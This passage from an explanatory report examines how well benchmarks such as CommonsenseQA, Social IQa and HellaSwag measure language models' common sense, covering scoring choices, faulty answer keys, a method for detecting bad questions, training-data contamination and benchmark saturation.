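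The model and its knowledge are the same in all three cases. Li and colleagues measured the effect on a seven-billion-parameter version of Gopher. They also varied the wording of the prompt and whether the program scored the whole text or just the answer.

| Test | Worst choices | Best choices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.8% | 70.5% | 19.7 points |
| PIQA | 62.5% | 78.7% | 16.2 points |
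| Social IQa | 43.9% | 48.5% | 4.6 points |
| WinoGrande | 59.7% | 62.0% | 2.3 points |

The true ranges may be wider, because the study changed one kind of choice at a time and did not try every combination. The scoring rule mattered most overall, but on Social IQa, turning the questions into ordinary sentences helped most.

Average log probability usually produced the highest scores, but it also ranks answers higher if they are probable without the question, so the highest-scoring settings may not give the best estimate of common sense. On CommonsenseQA, where most options are one or two words long, length should matter less and word frequency more. A common word like "house" may get a high probability after almost any question about a place.

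These choices can also make an added source of knowledge look more useful than it is. Shwartz and colleagues reported that GPT-2 scored 41.1% on Social IQa by itself and 47.5% with everyday facts from a program called Comet. Li and colleagues got 46.7% from GPT-2 alone by choosing better settings. When they gave their own models facts from Comet, ConceptNet or a third source, accuracy hardly improved and sometimes fell. With ConceptNet, for example, the seven-billion-parameter model dropped from 48.5% to 46.1%.

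### GPT-4 and open models on CommonsenseQA

By 2024, language models could match people on CommonsenseQA without fine-tuning on it. Palta and colleagues gave nine models questions from the development set, with ten solved examples in each prompt. The models saw all five options together and chose one, which made a scoring rule unnecessary. The published percentages fit a total of 115 questions, apparently the 125 sampled minus the ten used as examples.

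GPT-4 scored 84.3% and Yi 34B scored 86.1%, compared with 87.4% for the majority vote of people who answered the same questions. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about three points, so these results are statistically indistinguishable. LLaMA-2 7B, the weakest of the nine models, scored 64.3%. BERT-Large had scored 55.9% on the test questions after fine-tuning on nearly 10,000 other questions.

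Ten examples can't supply the everyday facts needed to answer the other questions. Unless the models had seen the questions before, most of the knowledge behind these scores must have come from their earlier, general training.

The format of the questions still mattered. In another part of the experiment, Palta and colleagues asked the models to rate each option without seeing the others, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with people's, while LLaMA-2 7B's had a correlation of only 0.18. The option LLaMA-2 7B rated highest was the one it chose from the full list in just 22.7% of cases, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4 and 77.2% for people.

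LLaMA-2 7B could thus often pick the right option from a list but could hardly judge whether an option was plausible by itself. It may have had trouble using the rating scale, and ties between whole-number ratings probably also lowered the match. Still, its score of 64.3% shows only that it could compare five options, whereas a person who knows the facts could probably also judge each option separately.

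### Ratings that disagree with the answer key

Palta and colleagues had people rate the answer options, mainly to check the answer keys. Five people rated each option, and nobody rated more than one option from the same question. If the key is right, the answer marked correct should get the highest average rating.

One question from Social IQa asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and making up for the failure. The average ratings were 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished", but the answer key does not mark "proud" as correct. All three answers are reasonable, and their order depends on very few people's ratings. "Relieved" received ratings of 5, 2, 5, 5 and 4. If the person who gave it a 2 had given it a 5, it would have tied with "proud".

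The top-rated answer differed from the key in 28 of the 125 CommonsenseQA questions, or 22.4%, and in the same share of the Social IQa questions. These keys are not necessarily wrong. When people saw all the options for the disputed CommonsenseQA questions, their majority vote agreed with the key 70.4% of the time. Some of the disputes must therefore come from chance differences between raters, or from people judging an option differently when they can compare it with others.

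But the ratings did identify faulty questions. The researchers read the disputed questions and found a clear fault in most of them, usually ambiguity or an option that did not fit the question. Most of the undisputed questions they checked had no such fault. The table shows how often models and people agreed with the key on disputed and undisputed CommonsenseQA questions.

| | All 115 questions | 88 undisputed | 27 disputed |
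|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 64.3% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 80.9% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| Yi 9B | 82.6% | 85.2% | 74.1% |
| Yi 34B | 86.1% | 90.9% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 92.0% | 59.3% |
| People, majority vote | 87.4% | 92.6% | 70.4% |

GPT-4 did as well as people on the undisputed questions. Disputed questions made up less than a quarter of all questions but accounted for 11 of GPT-4's 18 errors, compared with 12 of LLaMA-2 7B's 41. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes on clear questions, and a growing share of their remaining "errors" may be reasonable answers that differ from the key.

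### A question with three acceptable answers

One disputed CommonsenseQA question asks what you might do plenty of when you get together with friends to watch a film. The options are "see what happens", "enjoy stories", "pass time", "have fun" and "interesting". Palta and colleagues consider "enjoy stories", "pass time" and "have fun" all acceptable. A person with perfect common sense could rule out the other two but would have to guess among these three, and would be marked right about a third of the time.

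Questions with several acceptable answers could pass Talmor and colleagues' check because only one of the two workers who reviewed each question had to choose the intended answer. If both workers picked at random from three acceptable answers, at least one would choose the intended answer about 56% of the time (1 − (2/3)² = 5/9), and the question would pass.

Some faulty questions can still be answered. One asks what a person would need to do if the captain died at sea, and offers "cross street", "have a party", "experience life", "cross road" and "man crew". Palta and colleagues think that none of the options fits. But only "man crew" is related to ships, so a model could choose it by word association alone. Unlike the ambiguity in the film question, which lowers scores, a fault like this may raise them.

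### The highest meaningful score on CommonsenseQA

These results allow a rough estimate of the score above which CommonsenseQA stops measuring common sense. The majority vote disagreed with the key on about one question in eight. If the key was wrong each time, a model that always chose the majority answer would score about 87%. If the voters were wrong in half of these cases, a model that avoided their mistakes could reach about 94%.

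The 87% comes from a small sample, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 81% to 93%. The annotators also all lived in the United States and had at least an undergraduate degree. People elsewhere might find other answers more plausible.

Differences between models that score about 90% or more on CommonsenseQA are therefore weak evidence of differences in common sense. A model could exceed the ceiling set by faulty answers by learning which answers the question writers preferred, as KEAR may have done through fine-tuning, or by training on the answer key. CODAH probably has a higher ceiling, because its researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand and three people then scored 95.3%.

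### Finding faulty questions from models' answers

Palta and colleagues paid $1,052 to collect people's ratings of 250 questions. At that rate, checking CommonsenseQA's 1,221 development questions would cost about $5,000. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) developed a cheaper method that uses models' answers to choose which questions experts should check.

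The method starts from the usual practice of summing up a model's performance in a single average score. If that average really contains everything the test reveals about a model's ability, then the chance that model i answers question j correctly must follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i − d_j)))

Here a_i is the model's ability and d_j is the question's difficulty. A more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly. Models that answer one question correctly should therefore tend to do well on the others, and no two questions should be negatively correlated.

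A wrong key can reverse this pattern. Suppose 80 models answer a question whose key marks a wrong option as correct. Four of the 40 better models choose that option, compared with 12 of the 40 weaker ones. The models marked correct on this question then tend to do worse on the others, so the program flags it.

Experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine sets and confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions checked in a set. The faults included ambiguous questions, wrong keys and correct answers that the grading program rejected because of their format. The nine sets did not include CommonsenseQA or CODAH, and the closest was OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The accompanying data release, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, does include models' answers to CommonsenseQA, so other researchers could apply the method to it.

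Even a small share of faulty questions can change how the best models rank. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, about 5% of which are invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score before other researchers corrected the set and the second-highest afterwards.

The method would probably work less well on ambiguous common-sense questions than on questions with wrong keys. If three answers are acceptable, strong models may choose among them almost at random, giving a correlation near zero but not necessarily below it. The method could also flag good questions in a set that tests several skills. CODAH contains both idioms and counting problems, and if some models are better at one and some at the other, the two kinds of question could correlate negatively even if the key is correct.

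The models also need to differ enough from one another, because models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

### Questions that models may have seen in training

Contamination occurs when a model's training text includes the test questions, possibly with their answers. The risk is high for CommonsenseQA's development questions and all of CODAH, because their answers have been public for years. It is lower for CommonsenseQA's test questions, because the organizers keep those answers secret. Gopher's developers removed training documents that overlapped significantly with the tests that Li and colleagues used.

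*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that contamination is common across benchmarks. Balloccu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million samples from various tests. When Deng and colleagues left out parts of test questions, GPT-4 and Claude supplied the missing text suspiciously often. Neither result shows how much contamination raised scores on CommonsenseQA or CODAH.

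The disputed questions partly test whether GPT-4 had memorized the answer key. A model that had memorized it would give the marked answer even when another was more plausible. GPT-4's answers matched the key on 92.0% of undisputed questions but only 59.3% of disputed ones. It can therefore have memorized at most 59.3% of the disputed answers, and probably far fewer, because it would have matched some of them anyway. This is evidence against wholesale memorization, but there were only 27 disputed questions, and some could still have been in GPT-4's training data.

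Another check for contamination would be to compare a model's scores on CommonsenseQA's development questions, whose answers are public, and its test questions, whose answers are secret. Fine-tuned models already scored four to six points higher on the development questions before large language models became common, so the gap would have to be clearly larger than that to show contamination.

### Saturation

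A test is saturated when the best models' scores are too close together to tell the models apart. Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 tests, including CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag but not CODAH. They selected tests that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025. They also added tests from widely cited papers and their own searches, so CommonsenseQA's inclusion does not prove that leading laboratories still report it.

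They measured saturation by comparing the best score, s_1, with the fifth best, s_5:

R = (s_1 − s_5) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. Of the 60 tests, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large tests would not dominate. If the best model scores 90% on CommonsenseQA's 1,140 test questions and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is 0.93 (very high) using the square root, about 34, but 0.10 (low) using the full 1,140. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for all 60 tests, only 18.3% of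 the tests stayed in the same category out of five, although their ranking remained similar.

Akhtar and colleagues found that tests with secret answers were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 tests were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. Older tests tended to be more saturated, but the difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions reduce the standard error, and the formula then gives a lower index.

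Some researchers recommend larger and harder tests, regular updates and clear rules for retiring old tests. Adding more questions of the same quality to CommonsenseQA would separate close scores more reliably. But it would not raise the ceiling on scores, because about the same share of the new questions would have disputed answers.
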